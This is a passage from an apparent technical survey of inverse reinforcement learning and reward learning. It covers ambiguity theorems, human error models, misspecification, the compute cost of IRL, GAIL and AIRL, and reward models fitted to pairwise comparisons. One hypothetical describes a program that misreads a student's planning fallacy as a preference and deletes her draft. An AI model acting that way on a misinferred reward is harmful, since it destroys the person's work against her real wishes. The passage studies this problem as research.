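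Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible planner has to include the exact strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Someone has to decide how much of each price was a mistake, and people's judgements about this vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule. This is good evidence that the sensible pair is complex, but IRL has a problem even if the conjecture is false, because favouring simpler pairs would at best produce a tie between the sensible pair, three absurd ones and the opposite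 of what the person wants.

Varying the environment does not show which pair of planner and reward is correct. Amin and Singh could narrow down a reward by moving walls because they assumed that the agent always acted optimally. If the planner is unknown, the mirror image explains the behaviour in each new maze as well as the original pair does.

Yet people judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this to Hume's argument that no description of what is can establish what ought to be. They propose looking for the smallest set of normative assumptions that would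 let a machine infer the rest from data. A person's judgement that one demonstration is better than another would also supply information that the actions lack, although people make errors in these judgements too.

### Writing the biases into the model

Evans and colleagues had already tried the most direct approach, listing some known biases and inferring them together with the preferences. One such bias is *hyperbolic discounting*, under which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the first is worth $3.44 to her now and the second $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

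Their test case was a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two doughnut shops. A *naive* planner does not foresee that she will change her mind. She sets out for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A *sophisticated* planner with the same tastes expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program tested many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random noise, and calculated how probable each was given the observed walks.

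In one test the program received three trips as data, two to a doughnut shop and one to the café by the long detour. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. Evans and colleagues then showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54% thought she preferred the café.

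This shows that a program can draw a conclusion that simple counting would miss. But 0.59 is not far from an even split, and the margin of error on the human figure includes one. The program's answers were also compared only with people's judgments, since an invented character has no true preference. When the two agree, the program may simply be using the same normative assumptions that people do.

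False beliefs complicate matters further, because every additional kind of error the model allows gives it another way to explain the same walk. Other participants, asked to explain the walks without being told what the person knew, often wrote that she hadn't realised a nearer doughnut shop was open, or that she was heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. The program also rated such explanations above temptation.

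The list of biases also has to include the ones the demonstrator actually has. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. She has underestimated the work, a common error known as the planning fallacy. A program that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer from her late nights that she enjoys them, and could then delete her draft so that she can write it again.

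### Learning the biases from data

Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. Training can adjust the network or the reward to make the policy match the demonstrator's behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that this cannot work without extra assumptions, so Shah and colleagues tested two versions with different assumptions. In the first, the learner is given the demonstrator's true reward in 7,000 tasks, from which it learns her biases. It then infers the reward in 1,000 other tasks. In the second, the learner is given no rewards but assumes that she is close to optimal. It first learns to imitate simulated perfect planners, then adjusts both this learned planner and its estimates of the rewards to fit her behaviour. Both versions also assume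 that she has the same biases in every task.

The demonstrators were programs moving around 14 by 14 grids, on which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One was optimal and five had a bias, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Another six were versions of these with Boltzmann noise added. The score is the reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum:

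| Model of the demonstrator | Optimal demonstrator | Optimal plus noise | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87.3 | 8.5 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann noise | 73.9 | 90.7 | 79.7 |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 86.9 | 91.4 | 89.5 |
| Network that starts near optimal and adapts | 88.5 | 91.3 | 86.4 |
| Network that adapts from a random start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
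| Exact planning algorithm, no learned biases | 98.1 | 8.7 | 71.9 |

Learning the demonstrator's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using an approximate neural planner was much larger than this benefit. Their figures support that conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. For all six of those demonstrators, the exact algorithm did better than both learning methods, even for the five whose biases it ignored. With noise, its score fell as low as 8.7%, and its overall average was lower than either learning method's.

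The network with a random start confirms Christiano's point about prediction. The rewards it inferred were almost worthless on their own, but combined with the planner it had learned, they reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour. When the walls moved, it predicted the optimal demonstrator's next step 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the network that started near optimal.

Neither extra assumption is easy to meet with real people. Shah told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that knowing some of the true rewards was unrealistic. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning and so should be worth twice as much as one. That would work for small experiments. Assuming that people are close to optimal is reasonable for finding a way across a grid, but not for a smoker who gives in four times out of five.

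By the time of that interview, Shah mostly agreed with Filan that the Boltzmann model was a reasonable choice. An error model needs to assign some probability to every action and more to better ones, and the Boltzmann rule does both without any further detail about how people err. Shah accepted that an algorithm using it would still treat a systematic mistake as something the person wanted.

Some mistakes can help the learner if it knows what kind they are. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole, with one reward beyond it in each direction. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so the learner can't tell which one that is. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more.

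People who are still learning a task can also reveal more about their preferences than experts. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) describes a person who chooses between two options and receives an apple or a banana at random. An expert knows that the choice makes no difference, so her choices contain no information about which fruit she prefers. A beginner who receives a banana and then repeats her choice probably likes bananas.

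This works only if the program treats the demonstrator as a beginner. On a small grid, Giles and Chan gave a program 25 possible rewards, so a blind guess would be right 4% of the time. When the program wrongly assumed that the demonstrator had finished learning, it gave the true reward only slightly more than 4% probability, even after 181 trajectories. When it assumed that the demonstrator was still learning, the results were good in most cases, even with the wrong settings for how the demonstrator learned. Many experimenters already take the simpler precaution of letting people practise before recording them.

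### How accurate does the error model need to be?

No error model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much inaccuracy IRL can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which mismatches between the assumed model and the person's actual behaviour are harmless. It considers a learner that has unlimited data and finds a reward that would produce exactly the observed behaviour if the assumed model were right. A mismatch is harmless if this learned reward is still equivalent to the true one. "Equivalent" can mean that both rewards have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

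A learner that assumes perfect behaviour cannot tolerate any mismatch in either sense. The Boltzmann model still recovers the correct best policies as long as the demonstrator takes each action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. If the smoker accepted 40% of the cigarettes instead of 80%, the model would estimate the value of accepting, relative to refusing, as ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41. The size might be wrong, but the model would correctly infer that he prefers to refuse. If he accepted more than 50%, it would wrongly infer that he prefers to accept. The Boltzmann model gets the whole ranking right only if nothing but its value of β is wrong. Similarly, the related model in which the demonstrator earns a bonus for varied choices can tolerate only a wrong value for the size of the bonus.

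None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Suppose a taxi driver can take a fare worth 8 points now or wait two steps for one worth 10. Her discount factor is 0.8, so the later fare is worth 6.4 to her now, and with β = 1 she takes the first fare 83% of the time. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 mistakes her impatience for a lower reward and infers that the later fare is worth only 6.4/0.81 ≈ 7.9 points. If it then plans for her with a discount factor of 0.9, it takes the first fare, even though the later fare's true reward of 10 is worth 8.1 at that discount factor. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely check which one the person used.

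But the machine loses only a tenth of a point through its error. The theorems are about whether the learned reward is exactly equivalent to the true one, and Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies. They left the size of the error open and returned to it in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

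*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of the person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. If actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, then for any set of demonstrations there is a possible demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model and for whom every recorded action is the most likely one, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof makes this demonstrator strongly favour the recorded actions, but only within ranges so narrow that the rest of her behaviour hardly changes. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely to exist.

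For more natural demonstrators they proved a reassuring result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person.

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, averaged over the situations she meets. The constant c measures how sharply the probabilities of her actions change with the reward. The result holds only if her choices respond to rewards in a regular way. For example, if she already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues admit that some simple navigation problems violate this condition.

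They tested the result on three small grids, with simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They also collected games from ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then changed the assumed model of the player step by step from near-perfect play to something closer to the imitation. As they did, the estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily, and small errors in the model never produced a disastrous estimate.

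This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the pad, and Hong and colleagues assumed away the ambiguity that exists even with perfect demonstrators. Their bound also depends on how much the person's behaviour differs from what the model would predict given the person's true reward. Given the smoker's true preference for refusing, the Boltzmann model predicts that he accepts 27% of the time, but he accepts 80% of the time, and the bound allows a large error in the reward when the model error is this large. Nobody could detect the error from his behaviour, because the model predicts the 80% perfectly once it has been fitted with the wrong reward. In Lunar Lander the researchers could measure the error because they knew where the pad was.

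### When a simple error model is enough

Much of IRL's practical work avoids these problems. Christiano accepted that in sufficiently narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is approximately right. The Pittsburgh taxi study supports him, since a Boltzmann model of whole routes predicted the drivers' choices fairly well without any theory of their psychology. Skalse and Abate's theorem suggests one reason. Experienced drivers probably choose a good turn more often than any particular bad one, which is roughly the condition for the Boltzmann model to find the best policy. Engineers can also inspect the routes that a navigation system suggests and correct the system if they look wrong.

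Christiano did not expect the same approach to work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. People make systematic mistakes in such work, they disagree about which decisions were mistakes, and the consequences can take decades to appear. Improving on human judgement would also be most valuable there. In a narrow task where the demonstrator is nearly always right, a simple error model is safe largely because there are few mistakes to correct, and copying her would often work almost as well.

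## Why is inverse reinforcement learning costly to run at scale?

Even in a narrow task, where a simple model of the demonstrator's errors is accurate enough, an IRL program has to search for the reward. In the maximum entropy method, most of the computation in that search goes into one term, which compares what the demonstrator did with what an agent would do if it pursued the current estimate of her reward.

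### The inner loop

As in the taxi study, a trajectory ζ with total reward R(ζ) has probability exp(R(ζ))/Z, where Z sums exp(R) over all possible trajectories. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the reward function, which may be a few weights or all the parameters of a neural network. The program looks for the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. For one demonstration,

log P(ζ) = R(ζ) − log Z.

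To improve θ, the program needs the gradient of this expression, the direction in which a small change to θ raises it fastest. The gradient of R(ζ) is easy to compute. The gradient of log Z is

∇ log Z = (1/Z) Σ exp(R(ζ)) ∇R(ζ) = Σ P(ζ) ∇R(ζ),

which is the average of ∇R over the trajectories that the model currently predicts. The full gradient is therefore

(average of ∇R over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇R over trajectories drawn from P).

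When the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇R is the feature counts, and this becomes the rule that Ziebart and colleagues used for the Pittsburgh taxis.

Suppose three routes take 10, 12 and 15 minutes, and a driver's trips average 10.5 minutes. If the weight on each minute starts at 0, the model predicts that the driver takes each route equally often, for an average of 12.3 minutes. The driver's actual average is 1.8 minutes shorter, so the program lowers the weight. At −0.5 the model predicts an average of 10.8 minutes, which is still too long. At about −0.7 it predicts 10.5, and the search ends. The program computes the driver's average only once, but it has to recompute the model's average after every change to the weight.

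This is easy with three routes, but a driver who makes 20 three-way choices has about 3.5 billion possible routes. Programs avoid listing them by working backwards from the destination and calculating the value of each state, which is also how a planner finds the best policy. In a world without chance events, P is exactly the behaviour of an agent that maximises the current reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. So the program must solve a reinforcement learning problem to compute the second average, and must do so again each time it changes the reward.

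Ziebart and colleagues could do the exact calculation because they had a complete map. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) notes that this is practical only in small worlds with separate, countable states. A robot arm with seven joints would have 10¹⁴ states even if we recorded each joint's angle and speed on a ten-point scale. The program also starts with no model of how a plate will move when the arm touches it, so it has to learn by trial and error.

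Trial and error can be extremely slow. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that in the worst case a standard IRL method needs a number of trials that grows as kᵀ, where k is the number of actions and T the number of steps. With two actions and 50 steps, kᵀ is about 10¹⁵. The problem is like opening a combination lock that gives no hint until every dial is right. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) calls it a "strange inversion" that the program must repeatedly solve a hard problem in order to imitate an expert, which is presumably easier.

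### Sampling from a policy that adapts

In guided cost learning, Finn and colleagues replaced the exact average with an estimate from samples. A program can draw trajectories from any convenient policy q and weight each one by exp(R(ζ))/q(ζ) to correct for the difference between q and P, the distribution it is trying to find. A trajectory that q produces twice as often as it should then counts half as much. The estimate is unreliable if q seldom produces good trajectories, and the ideal q would already match P. Guided cost learning therefore alternates between improving q a little and using the new trajectories to update the reward, so it does not have to fully solve a reinforcement learning problem each time the reward changes.

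Guided cost learning made IRL practical on a real robot, with a neural network as the reward and no hand-designed features. People guided the robot's arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each of two tasks, putting a plate in a dish rack and pouring almonds into a cup. When the robot learned the plate task from a hand-written reward instead, it cracked a plate. With guided cost learning, it placed the plate correctly every time and poured the almonds successfully in 84.7% of attempts. An earlier sampling method's success rates were 0% for the plate and 10% for the almonds.

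The method makes the learned reward less reliable. When Finn and colleagues reused the pouring reward to train a new policy for new cup positions, the policy succeeded only 34% of the time, compared with 84.7% for policies trained on the new positions while the program was still adjusting the reward. The reward was accurate only near the trajectories that the program had sampled, so Finn and colleagues suggested keeping the policy and discarding the reward for such tasks. The plate reward, however, worked for new positions in the rack.

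The estimate of Z can also fail. With small batches, often no sample resembled the demonstrations, so the estimate of Z did not rise when their reward did, and the program could raise that reward without limit. Finn and colleagues fixed this by adding the demonstrations to the samples.

### Replacing the reward with a classifier

If engineers plan to discard the reward, they may not need to learn one. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proved that when IRL places no restrictions on the reward, running IRL and then reinforcement learning produces a policy that takes each action in each state exactly as often as the expert does. The paper's method, GAIL, trains a policy to match those frequencies directly.

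GAIL trains a classifier D(s, a), which estimates the probability that an action came from the learner and not the expert. The policy trains to make its actions look like the expert's, while the classifier trains to tell them apart:

minimise over π, maximise over D: E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π).

H(π) is the entropy of the policy's choices, and λ is its weight. The program alternates small updates to the classifier and the policy, so it has no inner loop to finish.

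GAIL needs few demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data that Ho and Ermon tried, while behavioural cloning, which simply copies the expert, never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. But cloning needed less data than GAIL on a task where an arm reaches for a target. GAIL removed the repeated inner loop but still had to solve one full reinforcement learning problem. This took about as much practice in the simulator as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed to train the expert from the true reward.

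Generative adversarial imitation learning does not recover a usable reward. When training succeeds, the classifier can no longer tell the learner from the expert, so it outputs ½ for every action. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) points out that this makes the classifier useless for training a new policy, since every action would receive the same reward.

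Adversarial training can also be unstable, because the policy and the classifier each change the other's objective as they improve. In a toy version, the policy adjusts a number x to lower the product xy, while the classifier adjusts a number y to raise it. The balance point is x = y = 0, but if both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, each step multiplies the squared distance from that point by 1 + η², so x and y spiral outward.

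Ho and Ermon limited how much each update could change the policy, so that noise would not change it too much. When Swamy and colleagues later needed a strong version of GAIL for comparison, they changed its measure of the difference between learner and expert, its reinforcement learning algorithm and its optimiser, and added a penalty to the classifier's training. Fu and colleagues tested an adversarial form of guided cost learning that judged whole trajectories, and found that its classifier overfitted easily and gave the policy little useful guidance. The method scored 461 on a simulated four-legged "ant", compared with 1,359 for GAIL.

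### Recovering a reward that can be reused

Fu and colleagues wanted adversarial training to produce a reward that would still work after the environment changed. Their method, AIRL, gives the classifier a particular form. Here D is the probability that an action came from the expert:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)).

The formula contains the learner's policy π, so the classifier only has to learn f. When D reaches ½, exp(f) equals π(a|s), which by then matches the expert's policy. So f is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities and remains informative after training.

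But this f rewards whatever the expert did, like one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate rewards, so it has the same weakness as a copied policy when the environment changes. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The terms with h have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb any shaping and leave g as the reward. Shaping depends on the next state, and therefore on the action, while g depends only on the current state. If the true reward also depends only on the current state, each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and the states are sufficiently connected, then g equals the true reward up to a constant.

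In one test, the program learned a reward from an ant with four working legs, and a new policy then trained on that reward with two of the legs disabled. The new policy learned to crawl forwards and scored 130. A policy copied from GAIL scored −59 and did not move forwards. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, so the learned reward was useful, but the policy trained on it scored less than half as much.

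AIRL did about as well as GAIL on plain imitation when AIRL's reward could depend on actions. Transfer requires a reward that depends only on states, and this restriction lowered AIRL's score on a simulated two-legged runner from 1,840 to 892. Such a reward cannot penalize hard left turns, for example, unless the state description records the turn.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that reward recovery is more stable with algorithms that learn only from the current policy's trajectories than with those that reuse old ones. However, learning without old trajectories usually takes more practice. Both that paper and *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) propose learning the reward from fresh trajectories, then switching to an algorithm that reuses trajectories in the new environment.

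### Starting where the expert has been

Swamy and colleagues reduced the exploration needed by having the learner start its practice from states in the demonstrations, which show where a good policy goes. If the expert has set 49 dials of a 50-dial lock, the learner needs to find only the last one, and it can then work backwards. With this change, the amount of practice per round grows with the cube of the number of steps instead of exponentially.

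A learner that always starts from the expert's states may not learn to recover from its own mistakes. In the worst case, its shortfall relative to the expert grows with the square of the task's length, as it does for behavioural cloning, whereas standard IRL can keep the growth linear. A compromise called FILTER mixes starts from the expert's states with ordinary starts. It outperformed both standard IRL and behavioural cloning in four of five simulated environments.

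All this assumes that the learner can start from any chosen state. Most simulators allow this, but nobody can put a real car back into the middle of a motorway merge at full speed. Wu and Choudhury instead add the expert's recorded steps to the inner loop's training data and use the expert's actions when estimating values. In four simulated tasks, their methods reached 70% of expert performance between 2.1 and 18 times faster than a maximum entropy baseline. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that such help is necessary because, even if the learned reward is high only along the expert's path, an ordinary learner must try all the other paths to find out that they are worse.

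### Language models and the same demonstrations

Some of these obstacles disappear when the agent is a language model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes writing as a decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and the next state is the old text with that token added. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model chooses "is", the next state is always "The color of the sky is". The transition probabilities are therefore known exactly. The program can also start the learner partway through an example answer by copying the text up to that point, so the assumption that Swamy and colleagues needed holds.

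The gradient still has its second term, however, which is an average over possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 500 tokens, so the program has to estimate this average by sampling. It needs new samples as the policy changes, and the model has to generate each one token by token.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to reproduce the same example answers without any of this. It is behavioural cloning applied to text, and it maximises

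log π(answer) = Σ log π(next token | text so far).

The probabilities at each step only need to add up to one over the vocabulary, so training doesn't require a sum over all possible responses. The network can calculate the sum over the vocabulary exactly. The model can also train on every token of a written answer in parallel, because the whole answer already exists.

By a rough estimate, an adversarial IRL method can take about ten times as much computation as SFT. A common rule of thumb is that generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per network parameter, and training on one takes about six. SFT therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token in an example. Suppose the IRL method samples four responses of the same length as each example, trains a reward network the same size as the policy on all five texts, and trains the policy on the four samples.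 That takes about 8 + 30 + 24 = 62 operations per parameter for each token in the example. The difference in time could be even larger, because tokens are generated one at a time.

Despite the extra computation, IRL may add little to SFT. Suppose the reward for each token is the logarithm of its probability under the policy. The total reward of a response is then the logarithm of the response's probability, the normalizing constant Z equals 1, and the maximum entropy objective becomes the SFT objective. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a maximum entropy method that places no restrictions on the reward would therefore learn the same policy as SFT.

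### Did the cheap alternative leave IRL without a role?

These points suggest that language model developers rarely used IRL because they wanted a good policy, and SFT produced one from the same demonstrations with far less computation. The theorems about ambiguity and human error probably had little influence on that choice. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise attributes the dominance of ordinary next-token training to its simplicity and scalability.

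This explanation works only if copying is good enough. The standard reason for doubt, given by Sun and van der Schaar, is that a copier's mistakes can compound. One wrong step leads to a state the expert never visited, where the next mistake is more likely. If a copier errs on 0.1% of tokens when it continues an expert's text, the worst-case number of errors in a 500-token answer is on the order of 500² × 0.001 = 250. A method whose errors grow linearly with length would make about 0.5.

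That is a worst case. The experiments with simulated robots suggest that enough data often prevents it. Swamy and colleagues gave every method 25 demonstrations, which was already enough for simple cloning to match the expert. They had to replace some of the learner's actions with random ones to make the locomotion tasks harder. Language models have far more text to copy, and they can usually recover from a clumsy phrase more easily than a robot can recover from a stumble. Still, SFT misses some of what demonstrations offer. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that IRL-based fine-tuning preserved more variety in a model's answers while maximising task performance.

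A more serious difficulty is that developers later adopted reinforcement learning despite the computation it requires. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's judgements and then train the language model to score well on it, which requires a second network and a lot of sampling. Fitting the reward model takes less computation than IRL because each comparison involves only two responses, with no average over all the others. But the reinforcement learning that follows takes about as much computation as it would with a reward from IRL. Developers also train models on mathematics problems with rewards for correct answers, and Sun and van der Schaar argue that this produces habits such as self-correction that are hard to teach by imitation.

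The extra compute IRL needed was decisive only because IRL offered too little in return. A reward that reliably separated what people want from their mistakes could have justified ten times the compute of SFT, since it could have trained a model to do better than its demonstrators. The theorems explain why demonstrations alone do not supply such a reward. Without it, IRL only imitated the demonstrators, which SFT could do with less compute.

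Sun and van der Schaar also note that asking users to write ideal answers at scale is prohibitively costly and mentally demanding, while choosing the better of two answers is much easier. SFT needs these demonstrations as much as IRL does, so the difficulty of collecting them cannot explain why developers preferred SFT. But it was a good reason for anyone who still wanted to learn a reward to use people's choices between answers.

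## How is a reward learned from pairwise comparisons?

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not perform themselves. A robot with many joints and a body unlike ours is hard to operate, so nobody can easily demonstrate a task with it, but someone can watch it move and judge which of two attempts went better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave this reason for doing without demonstrations. Two years after Paul Christiano posed the easy goal inference problem, he and his co-authors fitted a *reward model*, a neural network that scores behaviour, to people's choices between short video clips. They then used reinforcement learning to train a policy to score well on this model.

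Others had already made the same argument on smaller problems. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, were motivated by swarms of robots, where a designer knows what the whole swarm should do, but not what reward to give each robot or how each should move. Their method shows an expert one new behaviour at a time and asks whether it is better than the best one so far. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy in two simulated problems, driving a car up a mountain and treating cancer. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used pairs of short trajectories that began in the same state, though a program simulated the expert. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, added that in many real problems numerical rewards are unavailable,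 or engineers set them arbitrarily because the algorithm requires a number.

An agent that learns from people's judgments can also become better at a task than they are. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which an agent trained with people's feedback on its actions outperformed those same people when they tried the task themselves.

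### The training loop

A person could in principle reward the agent directly, but a modern reinforcement learning program needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can watch all of it. The reward model takes the person's place for most of that time. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
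2. The program picks pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. She chooses the better clip, declares a tie, or answers that she can't tell.
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the choices collected so far, leaving out the pairs she couldn't judge.

As the policy improves, it produces new kinds of clips, and the person's choices between them correct the reward model. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that this setup is a special case of cooperative IRL in which the person can act only by stating preferences.

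In the experiments on Atari video games, each run lasted 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps per second. Each comparison used two 25-step clips, so 5,500 comparisons covered at most 275,000 steps, about half of one per cent of the agent's experience.

The people comparing clips were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, and they took three to five seconds per comparison on average. The researchers told them to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw, but also told them what counted as better. For a one-legged hopping robot, the first priority was how far its centre moved to the right, and height was the tiebreaker. Contractors played each video game for five minutes before judging it. The experiments therefore tested whether comparisons could convey a goal the researchers had already chosen, and they provide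 little evidence about whether comparisons can uncover what someone values.

Using short clips made the method practical by reducing the human time each comparison took. Akrour and colleagues had asked experts to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. Shortening the clips helped only up to a point, because people need a moment to understand even a very short one. Longer clips were more useful for training the reward model per clip, but less useful per frame. The researchers chose the shortest length beyond which judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length.

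"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. On the simulated robots, a reward model also learned much better from comparisons than from each clip's true total reward, probably because those totals varied so widely in size. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

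### From choices to scores

To learn from a choice, the program needs a rule that connects it to the reward. Let r(A) be the total reward that the reward model gives to all the steps in clip A. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952, assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

This is the Boltzmann-rational rule for a choice between two options. The probability of choosing one over the other depends only on the difference between their scores, just as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

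Training looks for the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. In practice it minimises a *loss*, which for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Suppose the model scores clip A at 2.0 and clip B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82.

If she prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.82 ≈ 0.20. If she prefers B, the model gave her choice a probability of 0.18, and the loss is about 1.70. A tie counts as half of each answer, which gives a loss of 0.95 here, and training on it moves the two scores closer together.

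The loss also determines how strongly each answer changes the scores. When the person prefers A, the direction in which training adjusts the model's parameters is

(1 − P) × [∇r(A) − ∇r(B)],

so an expected answer moves the scores with a strength of 0.18 and a surprising one moves them the other way with a strength of 0.82. This is the maximum entropy IRL gradient with only two trajectories in it. The costly average over everything the demonstrator might have done becomes an average over A and B, so fitting the reward is now an ordinary classification problem.

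A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information and doesn't show how much better one clip is, so the sizes of the rewards have to be inferred from patterns across many answers. If people choose A over B 60% of the time, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and if they choose it 90% of the time, it is about 2.2. But if a judge always chooses the better clip, how often they choose it doesn't show how much better it is. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) note in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that rewards of 10 and 11 then produce the same answer as rewards of 10 and 100. The model can learn the difference between 11 and 100 only if its training data happens to include other pairs that link them, such as 11 against 50 and 50 against 100. In Seaquest, a submarine game, comparisons failed to capture how much more rescuing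 a full load of divers is worth than shooting enemies.

The loss also depends only on each clip's total reward. Suppose a five-step clip should total 2.0. The model could give each step 0.4, or give the first step 10 and each of the others −2, and the loss would be the same. But reinforcement learning normally uses the rewards of single steps. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) say in *PAWS* that this mismatch severely limits what policies can learn from comparisons. Their method keeps a Bradley–Terry-style loss but updates the policy on whole segments, and it consistently outperformed existing methods on simulated robots.

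### Careless answers and useful questions

Christiano and colleagues changed the basic model in several ways. The most important one concerns mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, errors become vanishingly rare as the difference between two clips grows, but someone who is tired or presses the wrong key can get even an obvious comparison wrong. The researchers therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which replaces P with

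0.9P + 0.05.

Suppose the scores differ by 10 and the person picks the lower-scoring clip. Without the allowance for careless answers, the loss is about 10, and training would distort the other scores to reduce it. With the allowance, every answer has a probability of at least 5%, so the loss cannot exceed −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. The answer also barely changes the scores, because the allowance already accounts for it as a careless mistake.

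The researchers also trained several reward models, three in most experiments, on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their scores. They used this *ensemble* to choose which clips to show the person as well. From ten times as many pairs as it needed, the program selected those for which the models' predictions differed most. This was a crude measure of how informative the person's answer would be, and on some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that it brought no improvement and slowed training, so they went back to random pairs.

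Robotics researchers have continued to work on choosing which comparisons to ask people to make. *CRED* (2026) chooses the environment as well as the two trajectories, looking for the comparison that would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. Amin and Singh had earlier chosen environments for demonstrations with the same aim.

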